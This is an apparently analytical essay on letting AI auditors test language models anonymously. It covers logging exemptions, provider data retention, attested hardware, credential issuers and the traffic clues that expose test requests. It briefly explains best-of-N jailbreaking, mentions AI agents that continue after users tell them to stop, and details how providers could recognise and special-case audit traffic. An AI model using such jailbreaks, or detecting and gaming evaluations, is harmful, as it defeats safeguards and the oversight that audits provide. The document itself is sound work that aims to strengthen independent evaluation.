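Lawyers, journalists and companies with trade secrets might want to pay anonymously, and LLM-Tor already sells anonymous access to language models. But a provider might distrust customers who hide their identity and apply stricter filters to all of them. An auditor would then learn only how the model treats anonymous customers, who may be a small minority. It would be better if the provider made anonymous tokens a normal way to pay, perhaps for the AI agent traffic that Cloudflare and Google have in mind for ACT.

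### Why a logging exemption is harder to hide

The provider can honour a larger quota without knowing that a request belongs to an auditor. A logging exemption, however, requires the request to carry some sign that it is exempt, because the provider's software logs every prompt by default.

Existing systems already check for such signs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an organisation without the required data retention gets an error if it sends a request to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. The company's software therefore checks the retention setting before the model responds. A provider could also vary the model's answers based on that setting, though the error is not evidence that Anthropic does this.

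The provider could instead log every request and let auditors ask for deletion later. The auditor could present a token after receiving the answer, when it is too late for the provider to change it. But employees could read the prompt before it was deleted, and the deletion request would reveal which questions were tests, so the auditor could not safely use them again. The main reason for the exemption was to keep the questions confidential, and this arrangement would not do that.

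### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Both companies offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing a request. ZDR is the closest existing equivalent to the exemption auditors would want, but it has several exceptions.

OpenAI offers its exemption from abuse-monitoring logs in two forms. Modified Abuse Monitoring still allows features that store data for the customer's own use. Zero Data Retention turns off some of this storage, such as the copies of answers that one of OpenAI's main interfaces otherwise keeps for at least 30 days. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for either form for particular customers, after telling them in writing. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep the content that its classifiers flag and let employees read it. OpenAI could not notify an anonymous auditor individually, and might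 have to withdraw the exemption from everyone who shares it.

Anthropic has made the largest change. Since 9 June 2026 it has required customers to accept data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Older models remain available under existing ZDR agreements.

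Some business customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications. Anthropic intends this as an interim step toward Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers store the monitoring data themselves. The retention rule also applies when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company instead of going to Anthropic.

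| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usual retention | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, or longer for legal or safety reasons | At least 30 days for Covered Models |
| Who can get ZDR | Approved customers, for a whole organisation or one project | Approved organisations, but only some of them for Covered Models |
| What the company may still keep | Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material | Flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, and the results of safety classifiers |
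| Checks that still run | Automated checks of each interaction, and scans of uploaded images and files | Real-time classifiers and enforcement for all traffic |

Anthropic says it keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy, so an auditor who is exempt from logging is still monitored. This matters to red-teaming groups because their most sensitive prompts are also the most likely to trigger a classifier. Anthropic's rules allow it to store those prompts for two years, while it deletes harmless ones immediately. An auditor would need an exemption that also covers flagged content, which ordinary ZDR does not.

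ZDR also excludes some of the most convenient tools for testing. Neither company offers it for batch processing, where a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, and OpenAI doesn't offer it for its own model evaluation tool. An auditor who wants to avoid logs has to send the prompts individually.

### Why providers want to keep logs

Providers have good reasons to examine requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A classifier that examines each prompt separately might miss the attack, but anyone who saw all 300 together would recognise it. Anthropic says the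 same of larger campaigns, such as espionage by states and extortion with stolen data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. The company argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because attackers can split their work across several sessions and accounts.

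In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems for zero data retention customers evaluate interactions individually, although the most serious risks may become clear only across several. Its examples include people who repeatedly probe safeguards and AI agents that continue after a user has told them to stop.

The companies initially chose different solutions. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns in related requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives a limited signal about the activity's type and severity, but its employees do not see the prompts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic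 then announced EFS, which also lets customers store the data and sends any warnings directly to them, without requiring Anthropic employees to review the content. Neither announcement reports how many attacks the longer monitoring has caught, so it is difficult to judge how much safety it adds.

These newer systems work poorly with anonymous credentials because they depend on connecting related requests, which unlinkability is meant to prevent. If an attacker with unlinkable tokens sent 300 variations of a prompt, a provider with logs could still find them by comparing the texts. If the requests all came from one account, a provider without logs could still notice that 300 of them were suspicious. A provider with neither logs nor the account would see each prompt as if it came from a different person, and would keep no copy to compare with the others. An anonymous logging exemption therefore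 removes more protection than ZDR does, and a provider could reasonably refuse it even if it didn't want to manipulate audits.

Storage controlled by the customer also identifies the customer if the provider has to write each prompt to that customer's own store. Several auditors could share a store run by an outside body, but using it would still reveal that a request came from an auditor unless the body also served many ordinary customers.

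### Why auditors cannot check that nothing was stored

An auditor who obtains a logging exemption still has to trust the provider to honour it. The provider's computers must process a prompt to answer it, so they can also copy it, and the auditor can't tell from the answer whether they did. Copies of 50,000 prompts and their answers, at 1,000 words each, would take up about 600 megabytes, which is too little for anyone outside the provider to notice.

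Auditors could test whether a provider keeps prompts that are supposed to be exempt from logging by inventing a company or a scientific result, mentioning it in a few exempt prompts and asking later models about it. If a later model reproduced the invented details, the auditor would have strong evidence that somebody had kept the prompts and used them for training. However, a provider that kept them only for employees to read, or to prepare for the next audit, would pass this test.

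Access records help a little more. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log of every time a reviewer reads retained data. It also lets some customers encrypt certain data with a key they hold in their own cloud account, where the cloud company records each use of the key. These records show the customer when Anthropic has used the key, but they would not show whether someone had copied a prompt before it was encrypted.

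Even an honest provider may store some data briefly. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours, including for ZDR customers, to avoid repeating calculations when prompts begin with the same text. Providers and auditors would have to agree on whether such temporary data counts as a log.

### What attested hardware could prove

Special processors can provide better evidence than a promise. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory secret even from the machine's operator. Through a procedure called remote attestation, a client can check which software is running inside before sending it any data. For an exempt request, it would work like this:

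1. The provider loads the software that runs the model into the TEE.
2. The processor computes a hash of this software and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. The signed message also contains a public encryption key, whose secret counterpart exists only inside the TEE.
3. The auditor's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version which independent experts have examined.
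4. If they match, the auditor's software encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the software inside the TEE can decrypt it.

If the experts found that this version neither stores prompts nor sends them elsewhere, the auditor has good reason to believe that the provider kept no copy. The provider cannot secretly switch to a version that stores or sends prompts, because the hash would change.

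*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working prototype that combines attestation of the CPU and GPU with an encrypted connection and a tamper-proof record of the software. The prototype runs on commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware, which makes the approach more realistic than one that needs custom chips. However, the evaluation used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The models that auditors most want to test are probably much larger and run on many processors at once, and the attestation would have to cover all of them.

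Attestation establishes which software received the prompt, but the experts still have to check that software for flaws or hidden copying. Providers may be unwilling to show outsiders all their code. Someone with physical access to the machine might also break the protection. The operator can still see the time, size and network address of each encrypted request. Anything the software is designed to send out, such as a safety warning, could also reveal part of the content.

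Software updates are a practical problem because each one produces a new hash. If a provider updates its system every week, the experts have to review 52 versions a year, or the auditors have to stop using the exemption until the experts catch up. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about such technology, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved difficulties. Tetali still expects such technical measures to give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and guarantees that outsiders can audit.

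A TEE might hide the exemption from the provider's employees and other systems. The software inside could check the auditor's token and write an encrypted record of the same length for every request, containing the prompt and answer for ordinary requests and random data for exempt ones. From outside, the provider could not tell the two apart when the request arrived. Anyone who later decrypted the log would find out which records held random data, but by then the auditor would already have the answer.

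The exemption would still be visible to the software in the TEE, so the experts would have to check that it affected only the log. They would also have to confirm that ordinary customers used the same software and model. If the provider reserved the protected machines for auditors, it could install a better-behaved model there, and the attestation would correctly show that the auditors had used it.

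### Sharing the exemption with business customers

Without such hardware, auditors need other customers who are exempt from logging. ZDR customers seem the most natural choice. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A provider would have to think carefully before giving these customers worse answers to influence an audit.

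Anthropic also says that the optional parts of EFS do not change the model's behaviour, prices or rate limits. If this is true, an auditor who had the same privilege as EFS customers could apply the results to other customers too. This claim comes only from the company, but researchers could test it by comparing accounts with and without these options.

However, the provider knows who these customers are. A bank sends requests through its own account, while an auditor would send an anonymous token, so the provider could easily tell them apart even if both were exempt from logging. To prevent this, the bank would have to use the same tokens as the auditor, and it has little reason to do so. Its contract already protects its data, and banks usually want records of who in the company sent what. EFS gives them more of this control, and anonymous tokens would reduce it.

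A reseller could help hide an auditor from the provider. Suppose a reseller buys access with zero data retention (ZDR) and sends requests from an auditor and 1,000 business customers through one account. The provider sees only that account and has to apply the same logging rule to all of them, so the auditor would not need to show it a special token. But the reseller would know who the auditor was and could read the prompts unless the auditor encrypted them for the provider.

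The provider would also have to agree to the arrangement. Anthropic's temporary ZDR option is mainly for customers' own internal applications. Some products built on Claude may extend it to eligible business customers, but under terms agreed with Anthropic. A reseller that admitted auditors without telling Anthropic might break those terms, but telling Anthropic would give it a reason to examine the reseller's traffic more closely. It would be better for the contract to allow auditors as customers from the start, without requiring the reseller to say when they are active.

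Business customers' requests may also look very different from an auditor's. A bank might send thousands of contracts to summarise, but it probably wouldn't ask how to make a weapon. An auditor would therefore be harder to identify among such customers when auditing summaries or financial advice than when testing safeguards.

### Sharing access with security professionals

Security professionals ask questions that look much more like red teaming. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give verified security professionals answers the normal safeguards might block, such as how to exploit a software flaw. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI said in April 2026 that its programme covered thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

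Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Red Team Access lets organisations carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25. If each user sent 400 requests a month, 75 users would send 30,000 and 25 would send 10,000. If a 2,000-request audit were added, each request would have a 6% chance of being part of the audit in the larger group and a 17% chance in the smaller one. With ten organisations of 75 users each, the chance would fall below 1%.

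The numbers could therefore be adequate, but these programmes generally require logging instead of offering an exemption from it. Anthropic requires participants to accept data retention unless their organisation already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models, in which case it allows zero data retention (ZDR) only for internal use. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for the programme, excluded ZDR organisations. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes a similar rule for Cursor's programming tool, where ZDR is off for requests to Anthropic's less restricted models.

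OpenAI also approves trusted access and ZDR separately. The Next Web reported that users at the highest level might have to give up ZDR. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* noted that restrictions apply especially when customers reach the models through another company, because OpenAI then knows less about the user and the purpose. Both providers allow more dangerous answers in return for knowing more about who is asking. An anonymous and unlogged auditor would want those answers without giving the provider that information.

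The programmes' other rules also make it hard for auditors to stay anonymous. Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations must keep this access in separate workspaces. OpenAI does not allow customers to resell the access or pass it on to outsiders, so a reseller could not mix auditors' requests with those of security firms. A company could change these rules for audits, but it would have to accept anonymous requests from the people it currently checks most closely.

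The auditor would also be testing a different product from the one ordinary customers use. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards for participants, and OpenAI offers some participants in its own programme a separate model for security work. If 30% of an auditor's forbidden prompts succeeded with this access, the rate for ordinary customers could be different. Trusted access is better suited to auditing what a model can do with weaker safeguards, or whether the programme treats its members consistently.

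Combining privileges shrinks the crowd further because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, fewer clients satisfy several conditions than satisfy any one of them. Of the 98,000 requests that other customers send without logging, perhaps 3,000 also use Red Team Access. If an auditor needs both privileges for 2,000 tests, the chance that a request is a test rises from 2% among all unlogged requests to 40% among those that also use Red Team Access.

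### Auditing without the exemption

For many audits, auditors may do better to accept ordinary logging and ask only for extra tokens. If enough customers pay with the same kind of token, the provider has a copy of every question but no label showing which are tests. Questions flagged by a classifier may stay in the log for more than 30 days, so auditors should not assume that they can reuse their test questions.

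This does not suit every test. A group investigating whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may have prompts it does not want anyone else to read, even if the provider never connects them with an audit. It could use a logging exemption for those prompts and ordinary tokens for the rest. The provider would recognise the exempt requests as tests unless enough other customers had the same exemption, but the exemption would not mark the other requests as part of an audit.

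## Who issues the credentials, and how an issuer could mark them

Whichever privilege an auditor uses, some organisation has to issue the credential. The issuer could be the provider, a regulator, an independent registry of auditors or a reseller. It could turn an auditor away, keep records that later help to identify the auditor, or secretly mark auditors' credentials so that they can be recognised.

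### Four possible issuers

The provider can most easily give auditors and ordinary customers the same tokens, because it already deals with both. But if it also checks who the auditors are, it learns their names, how many tokens each collects and when. Blinding still hides which tokens each auditor received, but the provider knows that an audit is coming. An outside attester can prevent this by checking the auditors and passing on their blinded requests without names. Davidson and colleagues consider this arrangement useful when the check has to identify the client. The attester should serve ordinary customers too, since otherwise the provider could treat every batch of tokens it signs for the attester as a sign of an upcoming audit.

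A regulator has legal authority over the provider and can order its own staff to keep auditors' names secret. However, politicians may pressure it, and it might be slow to approve an auditor who wanted to check its earlier findings. An independent registry, such as a non-profit that keeps a list of approved auditors, would be less exposed to political pressure but would need funding. If providers paid most of its costs, they would have some influence over whom it approved.

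A regulator or registry has little reason to issue tokens to ordinary customers, so its signature would mark any request that carried it as a test. Both would be more useful as attesters, with the provider or a reseller signing the tokens.

A reseller can sign everyone's tokens with one key. If it sells high limits to any customer who pays, an auditor can sign up without mentioning the audit, so the reseller has no list of auditors to leak. But the reseller depends on the provider for its business, so it would find it hard to refuse if the provider asked for customer records.

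| Issuer | Who learns the auditor's name | Who can refuse or delay | Who would have to share records to expose an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that also checks identities | The provider | The provider | Nobody, because the provider has all the records |
| Provider with an outside attester | The attester | The attester, or the provider if it turns away all the attester's clients | The attester and the provider |
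| Regulator | The regulator | The regulator, or the provider if it rejects all the regulator's tokens | The regulator and the provider |
| Independent registry | The registry | The registry, or the provider if it rejects all the registry's tokens | The registry and the provider |
| Reseller | The reseller, from its billing records | The reseller, or the provider if it ends the contract | The reseller and the provider |

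With blind tokens, shared records still do not directly link a name to a request. But they may expose an auditor who collected far more tokens than anyone else, just as a large purchase of credits would.

Putting the issuer in a separate organisation from the attester means that the issuer has no names to leak, but otherwise helps little. An attester that relays the requests already knows the names and the numbers, so it could expose the audit with only the provider's help. Davidson and colleagues likewise assume that clients trust the attester with private information, while the issuer and the verifier may be malicious. They also assume that separate organisations do not collude, and leave it to others to ensure this.

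An attester can stop an audit by refusing to approve the auditor or by taking too long to do so. If a provider releases a model on Monday and a regulator wants to know by Friday whether it is safe, a three-week approval process would be too slow. Auditors can collect tokens in advance, but only as far ahead as the expiry date allows.

Several issuers would make auditors less dependent on any one of them, but would also split the auditors into smaller groups. If a provider accepts tokens from four issuers and asks a client for a token from each, it learns which of the four have approved that client. There are 16 possible answers, so 40 auditors would split into groups of two or three on average. One issuer with several attesters is safer, because a basic token does not show which attester approved its holder. An auditor rejected by one attester could then apply to another. The disadvantage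 is that the provider has to rely on the least careful attester.

### Why an outside issuer needs public verification

Checking VOPRF tokens, ARC credentials or ACT credentials requires the issuer's secret key. This is a problem if the issuer is an outside body, such as a registry that issues VOPRF tokens for three providers.

The registry could give all three providers its key, but then each of them could make its own tokens. A provider could use these to query a competitor's model without being logged. It could also write forbidden prompts, attach tokens to them and complain that auditors were abusing the scheme. A thief who wanted the key would only have to break into the least secure of the three companies.

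With a separate key for each provider, nobody could use one provider's key to make tokens for another. However, auditors would have to tell the registry in advance which provider they planned to test, and each provider could still fake misuse on its own service.

Alternatively, the registry could keep the key and check every token for the providers. It would then see when auditors were active, and could interrupt an audit by rejecting all tokens for a few days. Audits would also stop whenever the registry's servers failed.

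Blind RSA tokens and group signatures avoid these problems because the provider needs only a public key to check them. But an auditor who wants ACT's hidden balance and refunds has to accept the provider as issuer, and needs an outside attester to hide their name from the provider.

### Marking auditors with keys and visible fields

Blinding stops an issuer from recognising what it signed, but the issuer may still be able to sign some tokens differently from others. The simplest way is to use different keys. To track one auditor, the issuer could sign that auditor's tokens with key B and everyone else's with key A. The provider could then pick out the auditor's requests by checking which public key verifies each token, without breaking any cryptography.

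An issuer could tell 40 auditors apart by using a different key for each one's tokens. A provider that issued its own tokens could recognise every test without telling the auditors apart, by using one key for all auditors and another for customers.

An issuer could mark an auditor by making that auditor's tokens with a different key from the one it uses for other auditors. If the auditor's software checks each finished token against the issuer's public key, it will reject these tokens unless the issuer gave that auditor the matching public key from the start.

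A visible field can serve the same purpose. Six bits have 64 possible values, enough to give each of the 40 auditors a different number. An issuer would probably choose something less obvious, such as an expiry date of 30 October for one auditor and 31 October for the others. Davidson and colleagues distinguish fields that the client can check, such as a date, from those it can see but not check, such as a fraud score calculated by the issuer. An auditor who receives a score of 37 cannot tell whether it describes a risk or is there to track them.

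The auditor's software can reject fields of the second kind and accept dates only from a short public list. But if the list allows three expiry months, the issuer can still give one to auditors and another to customers. The rules must therefore also fix the date, for instance by making all tokens issued in October expire at the end of December.

### A hidden bit that only the issuer can read

*Anonymous Tokens with Private Metadata Bit* (Kreuter, Lepoint and colleagues, 2020) describes a token marked with a bit that its holder cannot read. The mark was intended to help websites defend against attackers. If a website stops giving tokens to a suspected attacker, the attacker knows they have been detected and can change tactics. With the hidden bit, the site can keep issuing tokens while secretly recording whether it trusts the holder.

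The obvious way for an issuer to mark a credential with a bit is to use two VOPRF keys, one for each value, but a user could detect a change of key by submitting the same serial number twice with different blinding factors. A VOPRF's output depends only on the key and the input, so if the unblinded results differed, the issuer must have changed keys.

Kreuter and colleagues prevent this comparison by adding a random element to every token. We can illustrate the method with the earlier toy group, the powers of 3 modulo 23:

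1. The issuer has two pairs of secret numbers, say (4, 2) for customers and (7, 5) for auditors. It publishes a value derived from each pair.
2. The client's serial number hashes to 3, and the client and issuer together generate a random element, say 9.
3. For a customer, the issuer computes 3⁴ × 9² ≡ 6. For an auditor, it computes 3⁷ × 9⁵ ≡ 16. In the real protocol the client blinds the hash first and unblinds the result.
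4. The issuer proves in zero knowledge that it used one of the two published pairs, without revealing which.
5. When the client uses the token, the issuer tries both pairs and sees which one fits.

6 and 16 both look random to anyone without the secret numbers. The client can use the proof to verify that there are only two possible marks, so the issuer cannot give each client a different one. The scheme is fast enough for everyday use. Kreuter and colleagues measured 0.85 ms to issue a token, compared with 0.30 ms for an ordinary Privacy Pass token.

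A single bit in each token would be enough for the provider to build a defeat device. Kreuter and colleagues define unlinkability only among tokens with the same bit, so a scheme could meet their definition and still let the provider identify which requests were tests. The auditors could not tell that the provider was able to recognise them as a group.

The best defence is to refuse protocols that allow a hidden bit. Auditors can recognise the hidden-bit protocol because the issuer publishes two values and sends a different kind of proof. In blind RSA with a properly formed key, each blinded message has only one valid reply, so the issuer cannot hide a mark in its choice of reply. The same is true of ordinary VOPRF tokens if the client checks the issuer's proof.

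### Published keys and their limits

To detect whether an issuer has given them individual keys, auditors need to check that everyone has received the same one. Davidson and colleagues recommend that clients limit how many keys they accept at a time and check them for consistency. The issuer could publish its current key at a fixed address, and several independent bodies could keep copies. Before collecting tokens, the auditor's software would compare its key with these copies. It could also download the key through an anonymising service, so that the issuer would not know who was asking and could not send that auditor a different key. An attester that deals with many clients could make the comparison for them.

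With VOPRF tokens, an auditor and an ordinary customer could also test the issuer directly by submitting the same serial number with different blinding factors. If their outputs differed after unblinding, the issuer had used different keys.

These checks work only if there are few valid keys. Replacing a key regularly limits the damage if someone steals it. But if an issuer used a new key every day, and 40 auditors collected their tokens over 20 working days, each key would cover about two auditors. The issuer could do this openly, with every auditor seeing the same list of keys. A monthly key would put all 40 in one group, but a thief could use a stolen key for up to a month.

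A consistency check also doesn't prevent an issuer from reserving a key for auditors. All 40 auditors could compare their keys, find that they matched and conclude that the issuer hadn't marked them, while customers were using a different key. To rule this out, the comparison has to include ordinary customers' keys.

### When the auditor's own software is dishonest

Published keys don't protect an auditor against the software that creates their token requests. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) proves that manipulated client software can secretly break the unlinkability of Privacy Pass. The tokens look normal, but whoever planted the manipulation can link them to the user. Even an inspector with every private key the protocol uses, including the issuer's, could not detect the manipulation. The result covers blind RSA tokens, VOPRF tokens and ARC.

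The proof assumes that users can see only what goes into their device and what comes out. This would be true of an app with deliberately unreadable code, a smart card from the organisation that runs the scheme, or a phone in which a sealed chip does the calculations. Even a program with public source code is at risk if the operating system interferes with it. The result is not a general break of Privacy Pass, because it does not apply to someone whose software follows the protocol and runs on a machine that does not interfere with it.

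Auditors can meet this condition more easily than most phone users. A technical team can write or inspect the program it uses and run it on a computer it controls. The team should avoid client software from the provider or the issuer, even if an inspector has approved the issuer's keys.

However, measures against theft and resale could take this control away. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski expect that schemes that must tie tokens to one user will run the calculations in sealed hardware. A provider worried about auditors selling their access might demand such hardware too, but auditors would then have to trust its manufacturer not to expose them.

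Kutyłowski and Sobolewski also propose defending blind RSA tokens with a separate watchdog program that replaces the random values in the client's messages before they are sent. This destroys the hidden signal that they consider most dangerous. The defence fails if the device encrypts or signs its messages to the issuer, because the watchdog can then no longer change them. Some of the other manipulations they describe survive any change that leaves the tokens valid. The watchdog might help an auditor who had to use a sealed device, but only if the device's maker allowed it.

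The same technique could have a legitimate use in identifying people who misuse their tokens. Several independent bodies could share the key for reading the hidden signal, much as in threshold opening of group signatures. For auditors, this would be acceptable only if it were openly disclosed, since they would otherwise believe that nobody could trace them.

### Who could vouch for auditors today

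A scheme needs an attester whose judgement providers accept. Several public bodies have recently gained powers over AI audits, though lawmakers did not design these powers for anonymous testing.

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to do so for it. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would make the Commission a strong attester. But its request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, so the provider knows that an evaluation is under way. The article does not provide for undeclared testing, but it leaves the detailed arrangements to further rules, in which the Commission might be able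 to include anonymous tokens.

California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state gives each auditor a unique registration number and publishes the auditor's business name, contact details and a description of its services. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting a covered audit. The registry should open by 1 December 2027, because Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadline forward by executive order (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

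The registry could give an attester a list of names, but being on the list is weak evidence that an auditor deserves special privileges. The law requires the state to announce that registration is not an endorsement. The law also covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a university group that tests a model's answers on its own initiative might not have to register.

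A companion law, SB 813, offers a better basis for vetting. It creates a voluntary status for "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An attester could reasonably approve these organisations and do its own checks on smaller research groups.

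AB 1405 has no provision for undeclared testing, and some of its rules would limit what anonymity could achieve. The auditor must give the audited company a report with the results and the documents needed to support them. If those documents included the prompts, the provider could search its logs for them and identify the audit's requests. By then it would be too late to change the answers, but the auditor could not safely reuse the prompts. The provider could also search its billing records for the names in the public registry. However, the report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access, so an auditor could use it to disclose that all the tests were declared.

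Illinois's SB 315 includes a duty to undergo audits. Such a duty gives providers a reason to cooperate with auditors, but does not by itself entitle an auditor to send tests without notice.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The companies know who these evaluators are, unlike in undeclared testing, but the arrangement could still support an anonymous scheme. Evaluators with access to the provider's systems could check whether auditors and customers received tokens under the same key, and whether the software that runs the model could see the tokens.

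The evaluators' independence is a concern, because an attester that wants to stay on good terms with a provider may be reluctant to approve the provider's critics. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has worked with several of the large companies. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

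In November, a panel of experts convened by Newsom suggested that California should license auditors and consider having state officials assign evaluations to them, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the panel wants companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. An official who assigned evaluations could also act as attester, but the published proposals do not mention anonymous credentials.

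### Why a provider might agree

At present a provider would have to accept anonymous audits voluntarily, and it has several reasons to refuse. Auditors use computing time and may find something embarrassing. If they are exempt from logging, misuse also becomes harder to detect.

In return, the provider would get results that outsiders are more likely to believe. A sceptical customer may suspect that the provider prepared special answers for a declared test, but would have much less reason to suspect this if the provider could not recognise the test. This evidence is most valuable to a provider that expects to do well and does not intend to cheat, so agreeing to anonymous audits could help such a provider stand out. We could infer less from a refusal, because an honest company might also refuse over the cost or the risk of misuse.

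This incentive depends on whether anyone rewards the better evidence. A bank choosing between two models might see that both have passed an independent audit and not ask whether the providers knew about the tests. The provider that accepted anonymous audits would then have taken a greater risk for no benefit.

Lawsuits might provide a stronger motive. Under SB 813, if someone sues a company for harm that its model caused, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour. A company could argue that an audit it had no opportunity to manipulate deserves more weight, though a judge might disagree.

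Providers are more likely to grant extra requests than an exemption from logging. If an answer costs one cent to produce, 50,000 answers cost $500, which is less than the free credits that OpenAI and Anthropic already give researchers. Introducing anonymous tokens for ordinary customers would be the main expense. A provider that had already done this for commercial reasons could add auditors at little cost. But because the scheme would be voluntary, the provider could choose a lenient attester, set a low limit or withdraw after a bad result.

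### What a legal duty would change

A law could take these choices away from the provider. It could require large providers to accept any auditor an approved attester vouched for, to sign the tokens within a day or two, and to use the same published key for auditors and customers. It could also forbid providers to change a model's answers because of a token, and make it an offence for an attester to reveal auditors' names to a provider. The cryptographic designs assume that attesters and providers do not collude, and a law could give them a reason not to.

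Auditors would also need protection from retaliation, because a duty to accept anonymous tokens would do little for them if a provider could cancel the tokens whenever it disliked the prompts. An expert report that California published in June 2025 found that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The report favoured a safe harbour for independent evaluation.

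A ban on special treatment is hard to enforce without evidence of violations, and a provider could obey every rule while hardly any customers used the tokens. To prevent such low use, legislators would have to make the provider sell anonymous access to ordinary customers on attractive terms, which would interfere with its business much more than a rule about audits. A compulsory exemption from logging would be even harder to justify, because it would weaken the provider's defences against misuse while other laws require it to report serious incidents.

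A simpler law could allow approved auditors to open ordinary accounts without disclosing their purpose. They would blend in with customers without any new cryptography, but would be subject to the same limits and logging. The law could protect them from suspension by making providers consult an outside body before closing an account. But if that body intervened only for auditors, the provider could identify their accounts from its interventions.

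## What network data, timing and prompts reveal

Even if the issuer gives auditors and customers identical tokens, the provider may recognise an auditor from other features of a request, including its origin, timing and prompt. Payment trails and special privileges may also identify an auditor.

### Clues that accompany a request

Each request arrives with an IP address, a number that tells the provider's servers where to send the answer. Public registers show which organisation holds each block of addresses, and many universities and government bodies have their own blocks. If a regulator sends an anonymous token from its office network, the provider can look up the regulator's name in seconds.

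The auditor's traffic also contains information about the software that sent it. Headers normally give the program's name and version, and programs differ in how they set up the encrypted connection. A script that a research group wrote itself may look unlike anything else in the provider's traffic. The group can largely avoid this by using the provider's software library with its default settings.

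A program that sends one question every two seconds during Brussels office hours, starting the day after a new model comes out, doesn't look like a person chatting. Unlinkable tokens prevent the provider from counting one sender's requests, but it can still count the total. If customers who pay with tokens usually send 3,000 requests a day together, and an auditor adds 50,000 over a week, the daily total rises to about 10,000. The provider could reasonably guess that a newcomer sent about 70% of that week's requests. Prompt length is another clue, since ordinary prompts range from a few words to whole documents, while thousands of test questions may all be about 40 words long.

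Conversations are even easier to reconstruct. With many language-model APIs, the client resends the whole earlier exchange at each turn, so the tenth request contains the previous nine, and the provider can connect all ten tokens by reading that request. Tests of long tasks, which may take hundreds of requests, have the same problem.

Servers also tend to keep the intermediate calculations for text they have just processed, so that they can process a new request with the same opening faster. If 5,000 test questions share a long introduction, this cache matches them automatically. A commenter on Crapis and Buterin's proposal for anonymous payments described a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, that let even other users detect such matches. From differences in response time, they could almost always tell whether two requests shared an opening of only about six words. The developers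 have fixed the flaw, but the provider can still see the matches because it runs the cache.

The commenter also mentioned speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the answer and a larger one checks it. The share of the draft that the larger model accepts varies with the subject and type of task, so the provider can also use it to group similar requests.

### What relays remove

A relay forwards the auditor's request, so the provider sees the relay's address instead of the auditor's. The simplest kind works like the reseller discussed earlier, which forwards prompts under its own account but knows who sent each prompt and what it contains.

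Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard that *OpenPcc* uses for private access to language models, separates the auditor's network address from the prompt. The auditor's software encrypts the prompt so that only the provider's side can read it, then sends it through a relay run by another organisation. The relay sees the auditor's address but can't read the prompt, and the provider receives the prompt from the relay's address. This protection fails if the relay and the provider share their records. The provider also has to support the system, because it must decrypt the messages.

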